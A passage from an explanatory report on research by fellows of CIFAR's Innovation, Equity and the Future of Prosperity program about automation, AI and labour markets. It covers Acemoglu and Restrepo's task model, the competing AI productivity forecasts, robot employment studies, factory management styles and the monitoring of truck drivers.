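# Research on AI, automation and labour markets by fellows of CIFAR's Innovation, Equity and the Future of Prosperity program

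## The program, its members and the question they share

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) is a Toronto research organisation, founded in 1982, that brings together scholars from many universities in long-running programs. Since 2019, its Innovation, Equity and the Future of Prosperity (IEP) program has studied who gains and who loses from innovation. Some of the program's members study what happens in factories, trucks and offices when machines or software take over work that people used to do, and how voters react to this automation.

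Researchers disagree about what determines how automation affects workers. In a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, the outcome depends on the balance between the work that machines take over and the new work that appears for people. Other researchers emphasize employers, who can introduce the same machine in different ways. Still others emphasize politics, because governments and voters decide who bears the losses. Acemoglu and Restrepo are not members of IEP, but their model is the natural point of comparison for its members' work.

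### Four terms at a clinic's front desk

A receptionist at a dental clinic books appointments, answers the phone, argues with insurers and calms nervous patients. Each of these is a *task*, a unit of work, and together they make up the job.

If the clinic installs an online booking page, software does a task that a person used to do. This is *automation*, and it removes one task from the bundle but leaves the rest of the job. If the clinic instead buys software that retrieves a patient's whole insurance history in a second, the receptionist still argues insurance disputes but can now win some that used to be hopeless. This is *augmentation*, in which technology makes a person's own work more productive or more valuable.

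The *labour share* is the part of income, a company's or a country's, that goes to workers:

$$\text{labour share} = \frac{\text{pay of workers}}{\text{total income}}$$

If the clinic's monthly income is $100,000 and it pays its staff $60,000, its labour share is 60%. If new software then raises income to $120,000 and pay to $66,000, the staff earn 10% more, but their share falls to 55% because the owners' part grew faster. So a falling labour share does not by itself mean falling wages, and people who argue about automation sometimes misunderstand each other because one is talking about wages and the other about labour share.

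With the same booking page, the clinic can either cut the receptionist's hours or keep them and put the freed time into insurance disputes.

### How a CIFAR program works

CIFAR's researchers are employed elsewhere, mostly at universities. The institute pays for part of their research and brings them together. A program runs for five-year terms under one or two directors, with roughly 20 to 40 fellows and advisors, according to CIFAR's *Research Programs*. Fellows are established researchers who join by invitation and receive yearly research money without conditions on its use, while advisors give guidance to the program, according to CIFAR's *Fellows & Advisors*. Global Scholars are early-career researchers who join for two years. They must already hold a full-time academic post, and they receive CAD $100,000 to spend on research, students, travel or time off from teaching, according to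 CIFAR's *Global Scholars Program* (2026). They keep the title afterwards.

Much of the value of CIFAR's programs is supposed to come from their meetings. When IEP began, Mann (2019) reported in *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams* that each program meets twice a year and that members bring unfinished or unpublished work for the others to criticise.

Every five years, four or five outside experts spend two days reviewing each CIFAR program, sit in on part of one of its meetings and question its leaders. CIFAR's Research Council then discusses their report, and the board decides whether to renew the program. *CIFAR completes review of four research programs* (Farrow, 2020) describes a round in which three programs were renewed and one was not.

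### From the economic pie to "pre-distribution"

IEP came out of CIFAR's 2018 open call for ideas, and CIFAR announced the program in April 2019. Its first co-directors were Dan Breznitz, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, and Susan Helper, an economist at Case Western Reserve University and former chief economist of the US Department of Commerce. Amos Zehavi, a political scientist at Tel Aviv University, was associate director.

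From the start, the program's directors agreed that a society does not have to choose between growing the economic pie and slicing it fairly, although economists often frame the two as alternatives. In *A bigger, tastier, more equitable economic pie is possible*, an interview with Farrow (2019), Helper said that "the way the pie is created affects the way it's distributed". If that is right, innovation policy affects distribution whether or not anyone designs it to.

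Their example is Israel, which began investing in science-based industry in the 1970s and by the 1990s had a high-tech sector that could take in large numbers of educated immigrants from the former Soviet Union. Zehavi counted this as a social success as well as an economic one. Breznitz, the head of the new program, noted that Israel had been among the most equal countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, but ended up with one household in five below the poverty line. He also told Farrow that nobody has an effective way to predict the full social impact of an innovation policy, so governments make many of these decisions without knowing what the effects will be. The social effects of AI at work are similarly hard to predict.

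The leadership has since changed. CIFAR appointed Andrew Schrank, a sociologist at Brown University, as co-director in 2024, as Khan (2024), in *Shaping the Future*, records. The other new leader is Caitlin Zaloom, a cultural anthropologist at New York University, whose title in CIFAR's *Caitlin Zaloom* profile is still "Incoming Co-Director". Breznitz and Zehavi remain as fellows and Helper as an advisor. (Helper's Case Western Reserve University's *Susan Helper* page has the older title of co-director.)

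CIFAR's program page, *Innovation, Equity & The Future of Prosperity* (IEP), lists two founding years, 2019 and 2026. The second refers to the program's renewal in March 2026, when CIFAR's board extended IEP and five other programs and decided to wind down a seventh. For the new term, the group has narrowed its interests to AI, care and housing. It has also adopted the phrase "pre-distributive innovations", which *CIFAR announces research program decisions for 2025-2026* (Do, 2026) describes as technologies and systems "that shape markets toward equity". Pre-distributive measures change what markets pay, rather than redistributing income afterwards through taxes and benefits.

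The Max Bell Foundation, a Canadian charity, provides some of the program's money. It reports giving $400,000 for 2020 to 2025 towards a total budget of $1.48 million, with Zehavi, Breznitz and Helper as project leaders. It lists a second grant of $300,000 for May 2026 to May 2029, with a total budget of $3.86 million and Schrank and Zaloom among the leaders. If the two totals cover the same kinds of cost, the yearly budget has grown about fivefold. The second grant ends in 2029, but a normal five-year term would carry the program itself to about 2031.

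### The members who work on automation

IEP is small by CIFAR's standards, with 17 directors, fellows and advisors, plus nine other current and former Global Scholars. Six of these 26 people study automation or have done work that bears directly on it.

| Member | Field and university | Role in IEP | Relevant work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susan Helper | Economics, Case Western Reserve | Co-director at the launch, now advisor | How factories organise work around new technology |
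| Karen Levy | Sociology and law, Cornell | Fellow | Digital monitoring of truck drivers |
| Kenneth Lipartito | Business history, Florida International | Fellow | The automation of telephone exchanges |
| Jane Gingrich | Political science and social policy, Oxford | Fellow | Government responses to automation and how people vote |
| Nicole Wu | Political science, Toronto | Global Scholar, 2023–2025 | Survey experiments on automation and political attitudes |
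| Baobao Zhang | Political science, Syracuse | Global Scholar, 2021–2023 | Survey experiments on automation and policy preferences |

The roles come from CIFAR's listings, which give dates for scholars but not for fellows. Wu's affiliation is uncertain because the program's page lists the University of Toronto, while CIFAR's August 2026 scholars' brochure lists the University of Hong Kong.

Helper, Levy and Lipartito mostly study what happens inside companies, while Gingrich, Wu and Zhang study voters and the state. None of the six is known mainly for a general model of automation, which is one reason to discuss Acemoglu and Restrepo as well.

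### Where Acemoglu fits, and what counts as IEP research

CIFAR's profile page *Daron Acemoglu* lists the economist as a fellow of a different program, Institutions, Organizations and Growth, a program on why some countries are rich and others poor that ran from 2004 to 2020. The page still calls him a "Fellow" in the present tense, but CIFAR's news items on the Nobel prizes use the past tense. Philippe Aghion, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics for work on growth through creative destruction, was a fellow of the same program. CIFAR's *Institutions, Organizations & Growth* includes him in its membership list, and Khan (2025), in *Three longstanding CIFAR researchers recognized with the 2025 Nobel Prize in Economics*, dates his membership from 2004 to 2020.

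The two programs overlapped for about a year, and CIFAR sees IEP as building on the older one. Rutka (2024), in *Three 2024 Nobel Laureates among CIFAR's acclaimed community of researchers*, writes that the older program's foundations "continue to shape current work" in IEP. That may be true of the ideas, but no name appears on both membership lists. Acemoglu's work on automation is therefore not IEP research, even though it fits the theme.

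"IEP found" is usually the wrong phrase even for research by actual members. Lipartito published a history of women at telephone switchboards in 1994, a quarter of a century before the program existed. Wu and Zhang had both done survey research on automation before their terms as scholars began, which is presumably part of why CIFAR chose them. CIFAR's funding is also not tied to a fixed project, and it is seldom a member's only funding. CIFAR (2025) reports that members across all its programs received $288 million from outside sources in a single year. Global Scholars have to credit CIFAR as a funder in publications that the program supported, so the acknowledgements in their papers are a better guide to the program's involvement than their CIFAR titles.

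The IEP program has no common doctrine. Its members come from eleven disciplines, from anthropology to engineering, and share a question about who benefits. An economist who studies factories and a political scientist who studies voters can both take that question seriously and still disagree about where to find the answer. Their work is therefore accurately described as "research by IEP members", which doesn't imply a shared position.

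### Automation at home

One project, "Future of Home", belongs fully to the program because the program's two directors, Schrank and Zaloom, lead it. CIFAR describes it as partly an empirical study of how household automation relates to the gendered division of labour, meaning which chores and care fall to women and which to men, and partly an attempt to connect this with research on the future of paid work. Schrank and Zaloom do not appear to have published results as of early December 2026, so it is an open question whether they will find that machines narrow the gap between men and women.

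*The future(s) of unpaid work* (Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports that the average working-age man spends 18% as much time on domestic work as the average working-age woman in Japan, and 56% as much in the UK. People of working age in the UK spend about 43% of their total work and study time on unpaid domestic work, according to the same paper. The gap between men and women persists even where women earn as much as men, according to *The gendered division of household labor and emerging technologies*, a working paper from the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. Because these hours are unpaid, they are not counted in the labour share, so a machine could free up a great deal of women's time without changing that statistic.

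Lehdonvirta and colleagues, none of them IEP members, asked 65 AI experts in the UK and Japan how much of the time spent on 17 household tasks could be automated within ten years. They used a Delphi survey, in which participants answer alone, see the group's results and may then revise their answers. The average estimate was 39% of the time spent on a task. It was 44% for housework such as cooking and cleaning, and 28% for care of children and older relatives.

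This 2023 forecast is based on answers collected from a non-random sample of experts between September 2020 and June 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The most interesting result may be that Japanese men were notably more pessimistic about automation than the other experts. *The Future of Housework*, the Daiwa Anglo-Japanese Foundation's summary of a June 2025 talk on the research, reports one explanation: Japanese experts of both sexes expected domestic automation to be very expensive, but women tended to think it was worth the price, while men more often concluded that it was not.

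That is a reason to be careful with predictions of this kind in general. In the best-known one, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated in 2013 that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. Machine learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by eye, and an algorithm extended their judgments to 632 more. Lehdonvirta and colleagues object that later work treated those labels as ground truth, although a different panel might have labelled the jobs differently. They acknowledge that their own survey covers only how much existing human work machines could replace, not the new tasks machines might create.

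## Acemoglu's model: automation against new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2018 model allows for work that nobody does yet, unlike Frey and Osborne's forecast and the housework survey. In the model, automation can either raise or lower wages, and a few lines of algebra show when each happens.

### Output from a range of tasks

In Acemoglu's model, all the tasks in an economy lie on a line, ordered from those that suit machines best to those that suit people best. The line runs from $N-1$ to $N$, so its length is always 1. Machines do every task below a point $I$, and people do the rest.

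In the simplest version, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, total output $Y$ depends on the quantity $y(x)$ of each task $x$:

$$\ln Y=\int_{N-1}^{N}\ln y(x)\,dx$$

With this formula, buyers spend the same amount on every task. If a task gets cheaper, they use proportionally more of it and the bill stays the same. Workers' share of income is therefore just the length of their stretch of the line, and with $L$ workers the average wage $W$ follows directly:

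$$\text{labour share}=N-I,\qquad W=(N-I)\,\frac{Y}{L}$$

Automation raises $I$. A new task at the high end raises $N$, and because the line has a fixed length, the oldest task at the low end, which a machine was doing, drops out of use. For small changes, the wage equation becomes:

$$d\ln W=\underbrace{-\frac{dI}{N-I}}_{\text{displacement}}+\underbrace{\frac{dN}{N-I}}_{\text{reinstatement}}+\underbrace{d\ln\frac{Y}{L}}_{\text{productivity}}$$

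The *displacement effect* is the fall in labour demand when machines take over tasks. The *reinstatement effect* is the rise in labour demand when new tasks appear that people do better than machines. The *productivity effect* is the rise in labour demand when cheaper production expands output, including the output of tasks that people still do.

Suppose that $N=1$, $I=0.40$ and output per worker is 100. Machines then take over another 5% of tasks:

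| | $N$ | $I$ | Labour share | Output per worker | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.40 | 60% | 100 | 60.0 |
| Automation with a small gain in output | 1.00 | 0.45 | 55% | 104 | 57.2 |
| Automation with a large gain in output | 1.00 | 0.45 | 55% | 112 | 61.6 |
| Small gain, plus new tasks | 1.05 | 0.45 | 60% | 104 | 62.4 |

Wages rise only if output grows by more than 60/55 − 1, or about 9.1%. The dental clinic in the earlier example cleared that bar easily, with income growth of 20%. In the last row, new tasks restore the labour share, and workers get their full proportion of the extra output. (The row leaves out any further output that the new tasks themselves would add.)

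### How good the machine has to be

The productivity effect of automating one more task depends on how much cheaper the machine is than a person at that task:

$$\frac{d\ln(Y/L)}{dI}=\ln\left(\frac{\text{cost with labour}}{\text{cost with a machine}}\right)$$

In the example, automating only 5% of tasks has to raise output by 9.1%. With fixed amounts of labour and capital, that requires machines that do those tasks for about 18% of what people would cost. A machine that costs 90% as much as a person is still worth buying, but it lowers wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so" technologies, which displace as many workers as much more productive machines would but save very little money.

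That is the short-run result. If high returns lead investors to build more machines until the return on capital falls to its original level, the same equations imply that the average wage ends up higher than before automation, although the labour share stays lower. Much of the disagreement about automation and wages could therefore be explained by how quickly capital adjusts, and by the fact that the average wage doesn't show what happens to the people whose tasks disappeared.

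In the fuller version of the model, inventors create new tasks in response to prices. When labour becomes cheap relative to machines, inventing new uses for labour becomes more profitable, which pushes the labour share back up. This may not happen fast enough, or at all if taxes and business habits favour automation.

### One more robot per thousand workers

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) measured these effects in *Robots and Jobs* by comparing 722 commuting zones, local labour markets that together cover the continental United States. They scored each zone by multiplying every industry's share of local employment by the number of robots per worker that the industry added, then summing the results. A zone full of car factories therefore scores higher than one full of paper mills.

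A simple comparison of robots and jobs could mislead, because American factories might buy robots for reasons that also affect employment, such as worsening labour relations. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used robot adoption in the same industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden as an *instrument*, an outside source of variation. These countries were ahead of the US in adopting robots, so their purchases should reflect advances in what robots could do rather than US conditions. The method fails if something else affected the same industries on both continents. They checked for Chinese imports, offshoring and other possible causes, and found that the most exposed zones had not followed a different trend between 1970 and 1990.

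From 1993 to 2007, the US added about one robot per thousand workers. In a commuting zone, one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in employment by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, relative to a zone with no exposure. That is about six jobs lost per robot, including jobs in shops and construction that depended on factory workers' spending.

For the whole country, the estimated losses are smaller, at 0.2 percentage points for employment (3.3 jobs per robot) and 0.42% for wages, because other places gain from cheaper goods. The national figures depend much more on assumptions, for instance that robots cut costs by 30% and that one robot does the work of three people, and Acemoglu and Restrepo advise more caution with them.

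The best evidence for the task model in particular comes from comparing robots with other investment. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no negative effects on jobs or wages from IT equipment or from capital in general, which fits the idea that replacing people in tasks is different from giving them better tools. But the version of the model in the robot study includes displacement and an opposing productivity effect, with no new tasks, so the results provide little evidence about reinstatement.

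### Why Germany looked different

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) used a similar measure of local exposure to study Germany, which had far more robots per worker than the US. It found that robots displaced manufacturing jobs but that new service jobs fully offset the loss. An earlier version, *German Robots* (Südekum, Dauth and colleagues), estimated that each robot displaced two manufacturing jobs, or roughly 275,000 in total between 1994 and 2014.

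Since the methods are alike, the difference probably comes from how the German and US economies adjusted. German workers who already had a job at a robot-using plant became more likely to stay there, often in new tasks. *Adjusting to Robots* (2018), a set of slides by Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, points to retraining within firms and to laws that make dismissal expensive. Germany also exported more than six times as much robotics equipment per worker as the US, according to Acemoglu and Restrepo, so some of the income from automation elsewhere presumably went to German firms.

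In Germany, automation mostly hurt young people entering the labour market, who found fewer factory jobs open to them. The 2018 slides also report that wages and the labour share fell while productivity rose. In the model's terms, Germany had the displacement effect too, but it affected pay and hiring instead of the total number of jobs.

### Two forecasts from one formula

Acemoglu then applied the task model to AI in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025, first released in 2024) to forecast the gain in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to all the labour and capital used to produce it. The calculation uses Hulten's theorem, by which a cost reduction in one part of the economy produces an economy-wide gain of roughly that part's share of GDP times the saving.

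$$\text{TFP gain}=\text{share of tasks affected}\times\text{average cost saving}$$

Each factor is itself a product of two numbers. Philippe Aghion and the economist Simon Bunel put other numbers into the same formula, and Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, arrived at a gain ten times as large. The inputs appear side by side in the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator last updated in November 2026:

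| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where AI is worth its cost | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour share in the exposed tasks | 53.5% | 57% |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** |
| **TFP gain per year, in percentage points** | **0.07** | **0.68** |

Acemoglu estimated that AI affects 20% × 23% = 4.6% of tasks and saves 27% × 53.5% = 14.4% of their cost, which gives a product of 0.66%. (Aghion and Bunel attribute the 57% to Acemoglu as well, but that figure would give 0.71%.) Acemoglu considered even 0.66% too high and lowered it to 0.53%, because the early experiments had tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn.

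The largest disagreement is about exposure. Acemoglu's 20% comes from a task-by-task study of where a language model would save a lot of time in each occupation. The 60% comes from a study that rated the abilities each job requires. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that this second study does not measure shares of GDP, and they assume the GDP figure would be similar.

The 23% comes from research on computer vision, which found that at current prices AI would pay for itself in only 23% of the vision tasks it could do. Keeping that number for ten years means assuming that AI won't get cheaper. Aghion and Bunel assume computing costs fall by 22% a year, which raises the share to about 50% after a decade. If costs halved every year, the share would be about 80%.

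To estimate savings, Acemoglu averaged a 14% gain in output per hour among customer service agents and a 40% reduction in the time taken for professional writing. Aghion and Bunel used a later, higher figure for the customer service agents and added an experiment in which programmers finished a task 55.8% faster. Acemoglu had left out that experiment because the task was so narrow. Both averages mix units, since taking 40% less time to write a text means producing 67% more per hour.

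The weakest inputs in the two estimates are Acemoglu's 23% for the share of exposed tasks that are profitable to automate and Aghion and Bunel's 60% for the share of tasks exposed to AI. Combining Acemoglu's exposure figure with Aghion and Bunel's other three inputs gives a productivity gain of about 2.3% over ten years, or 0.23 percentage points a year, which seems more defensible than either published estimate.

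Even with perfect inputs, the formula would miss some effects of AI. It covers only the production of existing goods and services, but Aghion and Bunel note that AI may also speed up the discovery of new ideas, which could raise growth permanently. They add that a lack of competition among AI suppliers could hold growth back. The economists Jones and Tonetti object that a firm typically switches from a person to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving, and a one-off cost saving does not capture that.

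### The forecasts against the evidence of 2026

Both forecasts run to about 2034, so neither has failed yet. But the experiments behind them tested chatbots and coding assistants from 2023 or earlier, and AI agents now often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. Newer scenarios by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues (2026), which the MIT Stone Center includes in its comparison, span a much wider range, with TFP gains of 0.7%, 3.1% or 13.4% within six years. Even the modest scenario reaches Acemoglu's ten-year total by 2030.

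Generative AI has also spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did, according to research cited in the Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*

Acemoglu's forecast still looks good against measured productivity. *Firm Data on AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper from February 2026, surveyed about 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. More than 80% reported no change in productivity over the previous three years, even though the share of firms using AI had risen from 61% to 71% in one year. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. That is almost 0.5 percentage points a year, much closer to Aghion and Bunel's estimate than to Acemoglu's.

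A delay would not be surprising. Aghion and Bunel write that electricity took about thirty years to raise factory productivity because factories had been built around a central shaft that drove all the machines. The gains came once each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the floor. National statistics will not soon show which forecast is right, because productivity growth often varies by more than a percentage point from one year to the next, which is enough to hide the gain that either forecast predicts.

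### AI and employment so far

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the US, to track employment by age and occupation. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones. The comparison controls for anything that affected a whole firm, such as a drop in its sales. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and did not appear where they mostly use it to augment their own work.

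This fits the displacement effect well and resembles Germany, where robots also reduced young people's chances of being hired while protecting existing workers' jobs. The timing is a problem, however, because the decline began within months of ChatGPT's release, when few firms had reorganised work around it and technology companies were cutting back after a hiring boom. The results were similar when technology firms were excluded, but the method cannot rule out some other change that hurt junior staff in these occupations.

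For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 Danish workplaces and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time on average, but their earnings and hours did not change measurably, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 1%. There was a small reinstatement effect, as new tasks appeared for 8.4% of workers, including some who did not use chatbots themselves, such as teachers who now have to check homework for AI use.

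Both results can be true. The Danish study mainly compares people who have jobs, and a firm that stops hiring graduates does not reduce the pay or hours of its current staff. Its data also end in 2024, before agents were in common use. The executives in *Firm Data on AI* mostly reported no effect on employment up to early 2026, but expected AI to cut it by 0.7% over the next three years.

Radiology shows that a technology can advance a long way without reducing employment. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. The Chicago Booth Review reports that the US now has more than 500 officially cleared AI imaging products and a shortage of radiologists. Reading scans is only one of a radiologist's tasks, and an ageing population needs more scans.

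### Acemoglu's current view

Acemoglu still expects slow change. Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), a Chinese translation of an essay from July, forecasts that AI will be able to fully replace less than 5% of work in the next ten years, very close to the 4.6% in the 2024 calculation. The essay's historical example is speech recognition. Dragon NaturallySpeaking was 95% accurate in 1997, but consumers got little out of the technology for two decades.

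The essay also says that AI's achievements in programming and radiology are limited to laboratory conditions. That is out of date, since programmers and hospitals use these tools every day. If Acemoglu turns out to be right about the 5%, it will more likely be because organisations change slowly than because of AI's limitations.

Acemoglu thinks slow change can still do harm. The essay warns of higher unemployment and inequality unless developers build AI around workers. Acemoglu has also called selling AI agents as replacements for people "a losing proposition" (quoted by the MIT Stone Center). In posts from October 2026, which Gans (2026) collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Acemoglu grants that current models have "impressive capabilities" and that AI could be transformative. He concludes that democratic institutions should decide its direction.

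## Employers' choices: factories, trucks and telephone exchanges

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, a machine takes over a task when it does the task more cheaply than a person. The employer still has to decide who runs the machine and what happens to the rest of the job. One medium-sized car-parts maker runs automated plants in Germany and the US. In Germany, technicians set up and run the machines. In the US, technicians set them up and operators run them. The American plant completes fewer set-ups and takes longer to fix faults.

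Helper, Martins and Seamans make the comparison in *Who Profits from Industry 4.0?*, a study of the American car industry. "Industry 4.0" means using robots, sensors and AI together in factories. Helper, now an IEP advisor, began the research before the program existed.

### Who programs the machine

Helper and colleagues' best historical example is the machine tool, which cuts metal into precise parts. Skilled machinists used to choose the sequence of cuts, the tool and the speed. From the 1950s to the 1970s, the US Air Force funded the development of automated machine tools, aiming to make complex parts without depending on skilled labour. A simple option, "record playback", would have recorded a machinist's actions and repeated them. The Air Force and its contractors rejected it in favour of an abstract programming method that was at first expensive and prone to faults.

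When computers began to control the machines, some plants taught machinists to program. More often, firms gave the programming to engineers and left machinists to watch for errors. By 2016, the median programmer of these machines earned $24.32 an hour and the median operator $18.21. Yet plants that combined the two jobs were more productive, even after accounting for the higher pay. The historian David Noble argues that managers accepted lower productivity to weaken machinists' bargaining power. Combining the jobs may not be what made plants more productive, since well-run plants might combine them and also do other things better. But the rejection of record playback shows that engineers had more than one way to automate the same task.

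### Two ways to run a car factory

Between 2016 and 2018, Helper and colleagues visited two carmakers, 13 parts suppliers, a robot maker and three integrators, which are companies that install robots for manufacturers. They talked to owners, engineers, technicians and production workers, and interviewed others by phone, including staff of two unions. They found two common styles of management:

| | Taylorist | Pragmatist |
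|---|---|---|
| Who analyses production | Planners and engineers | Shop-floor workers together with engineers |
| View of production data | Analysts can interpret them anywhere | Interpreting them takes knowledge of the place they came from |
| Main use of automation | Replacing workers | Helping workers improve the process |
| Dealings with suppliers | Competitive bidding and explicit contracts | Close, long-term cooperation |

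Taylorism is named after the American engineer Frederick Taylor, and the Pragmatist style after the philosophy of John Dewey. American-owned car companies have historically been closer to Taylorism, and Japanese and German ones to the Pragmatist style, although the difference has narrowed.

Much of the argument depends on whether production data lose their meaning away from the shop floor. At one large carmaker, a machine-vision system that used cameras to inspect products sometimes rejected good ones. The cause was the large skylights in the roof. When cloudy weather coincided with a particular position of the sun, the cameras produced poor images and the system flagged more parts as defective.

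Suppose such a system rejects 2% of parts on most days and 6% on some. An analyst in another city who has only the inspection records will see the rejection rate triple and will probably look for a worn tool or a bad batch of metal. People in the plant can see that the parts are fine and that poor light is causing the extra rejections.

At an industry reception, Helper and colleagues heard a young engineer tell a veteran purchasing director from a Japanese carmaker that the answer was to collect more data. For example, the engineer suggested fitting a heat sensor to a machine that overheats and drills its holes too large. The director liked the idea but thought that waiting for a perfect set-up would leave expensive equipment idle. The director also doubted that anyone could judge from a distance how close a robot arm can safely get to a mould.

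The engineer's side of this argument has become stronger since 2017, because AI systems can now search many more kinds of data for patterns. But they can detect the weather's effect only if the data include the weather, and the person who thinks of recording it may well work under the skylight. Helper and colleagues also describe a designer of stamping dies who knew from experience how new alloys spring back after pressing. The designer sent corrections to the software developers, who built them into their models. Carmakers then demanded tighter control of the process, and designers needed their experience again.

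Automation had mixed effects even within one supplier of about 50 people. Workers who ran its robots needed more skill because they now did basic troubleshooting and restarts. Inspectors needed less because cameras were used to determine which parts passed. When a labelling machine displaced one worker, the firm promoted her to a better-paid role coordinating materials and staff. The chief executive said the firm would not really need that role once it had the process under control.

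In a 2011 survey of car-parts suppliers, most plant managers disagreed that information technology reduces the need for analytical skill on the shop floor, but a sizeable minority agreed. Plants whose managers disagreed paid higher wages and trained more of their workers. In an earlier draft, *Value Migration and Industry 4.0*, Helper, Martins and Seamans (2017) caution that few firms answered both the question about skill and the one about wages. It could also be that having skilled workers leads managers to value skill, rather than the other way round.

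### Who keeps the gains

Helper and colleagues distinguish *value creation*, the worth of what firms and workers produce, from *value capture*, the return each receives. They make six propositions about Industry 4.0, most of which depend on how much context the data need.

If analysts can use data without knowing the context, the industry creates more value when "digital entrants" take a leading role. These are robot makers, integrators and data-analysis firms that work across many industries and can apply what they learn in one plant to others. The industry creates more value with manufacturers still in the lead if only people who know the process can interpret the data.

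Manufacturers that see the entrants as a threat will build their own skills in automation and data analysis. Those that succeed will learn more about their suppliers' and customers' operations, which shifts value towards the manufacturers. Pragmatist manufacturers should create and capture more value than Taylorist ones, because a company that knows little about its own process has to pay an outsider who knows more. Both kinds will try to influence the technology. Pragmatists, for example, will want displays that operators can read without special training.

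The personal computer industry shows how much value manufacturers could lose to their suppliers. Computer makers' share of the industry's stock-market value fell from over 80% in 1978 to under 20% in 2005, as suppliers such as Intel and Microsoft gained power. In the car industry, a robot maker and an integrator had already argued over who would control the data from a customer's production line. They settled the dispute by using the data for a joint consulting business.

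The propositions' implications for workers are less clear. If the company needs operators to interpret its data, they are harder to replace and can ask for more pay. But the owners of a Pragmatist factory could use the operators' knowledge and keep the gains for themselves. Helper and colleagues did not measure how the gains were divided, and they acknowledge that some Pragmatist managers put workers under so much pressure that critics call it "management by stress".

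Interviews are a good way to discover something like the skylight problem, which might never appear in a statistical study, but they cannot show how often such problems occur or whether a management style caused a plant's results. Helper and colleagues deliberately chose firms with different approaches, and trade groups helped arrange the visits, so the proportions in their sample mean little. Mass production of cars is also unlike most other work. Industry 4.0 had hardly begun, and one integrator reported doing no work of that kind. The propositions were forecasts that nobody could test for several years.

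### What happened in 28,500 plants

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by McElheran, Yang and colleagues, none of whom is an IEP member, provides a partial test. They worked with the US Census Bureau on a 2021 survey of about 28,500 manufacturing plants. They also compared about 55,000 firms in 2012 and 2017 and followed their growth until 2021. The data predate ChatGPT and cover uses such as machine vision and predictive maintenance. About 23% of plants used some form of AI.

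AI lowered productivity at first. In the 2021 survey, plants with one standard deviation more AI use were 1.3% less productive than otherwise similar plants. Comparing each firm with itself in 2012 and 2017 gives a loss of about 2%. A third method gives a loss of 44%, but only for the roughly 3% of plants in the sample whose use of AI depended on whether they had the expertise. This method relies on managers' own opinions of whether their plants lacked AI expertise, and managers who overrate that expertise may also run their plants badly in other ways. The smaller estimates are probably a better guide to the typical plant.

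The gains came later, among firms that survived until 2021. Those with one standard deviation more AI use in 2017 had about 0.8% more employment growth over the four years, while employment in the whole sector fell by 1.5%. Their sales and productivity also grew slightly faster. Leaving out the firms that closed probably overstates AI's benefits. Young firms did best, and the estimates imply that the initial loss affected only firms older than about 13 years.

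When plants more than 25 years old adopted AI, they tended to drop management practices that used frontline workers' knowledge, which is the most relevant result for Helper's argument. Fewer non-managers reviewed performance figures, and fewer workers knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues estimate that the loss of such practices explains about half of the fall in productivity at older plants. The estimate is rough, partly because the value it assigns to good management comes from an experiment in Indian factories.

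That is what a Pragmatist would expect, but some of the other results favour the Taylorist view. Losses were smaller in plants that continuously make a few products, where conditions are stable and data from one day are a good guide to the next. Plants also had about 40% higher labour productivity if other plants in the same firm used AI, so some of what a company learns from its data does seem to be useful elsewhere. (This estimate uses the same questionable method as the 44%.)

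AI also reduced employment in the short run, which is consistent with the displacement effect, and plants bought more robots. The survey does not show which workers left or what happened to their pay.

Helper has since applied the same reasoning to humanoid robots in car factories. In August 2026, Helper told the New York Times that automation can raise productivity by reducing the need for labour, but that careless implementation could leave fewer workers in duller, worse-paid jobs. Case Western Reserve University reported the comments in *Weatherhead’s Susan Helper cautioned about the implementation of humanoid robots* (2026).

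### Monitoring truck drivers

Long-haul truck drivers used to escape close supervision because they worked hundreds of miles from their managers. The IEP fellow Karen Levy began studying them in 2011 after hearing a radio report about plans for compulsory electronic monitoring. According to New America's *In it for the Long Haul* (2022), Levy drove to a truck stop that afternoon to talk to drivers. Over the following years, Levy interviewed many more drivers, met managers, regulators and labour organisers, sat in on meetings and read the trade press.

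US law limits how long truckers may drive before they rest. Drivers recorded their hours in paper logs, which were easy to falsify, until the government made electronic logging devices compulsory in 2017. The rules only require the devices to store data about working time, but companies can add software that follows a truck minute by minute and reports hard braking, according to The Wall Street Journal's *‘Data Driven’ Review*. Since companies had to buy the hardware, extra monitoring cost them little. Levy's *Data Driven* (2022) describes companies that use the monitoring data to give drivers scorecards comparing them with their colleagues.

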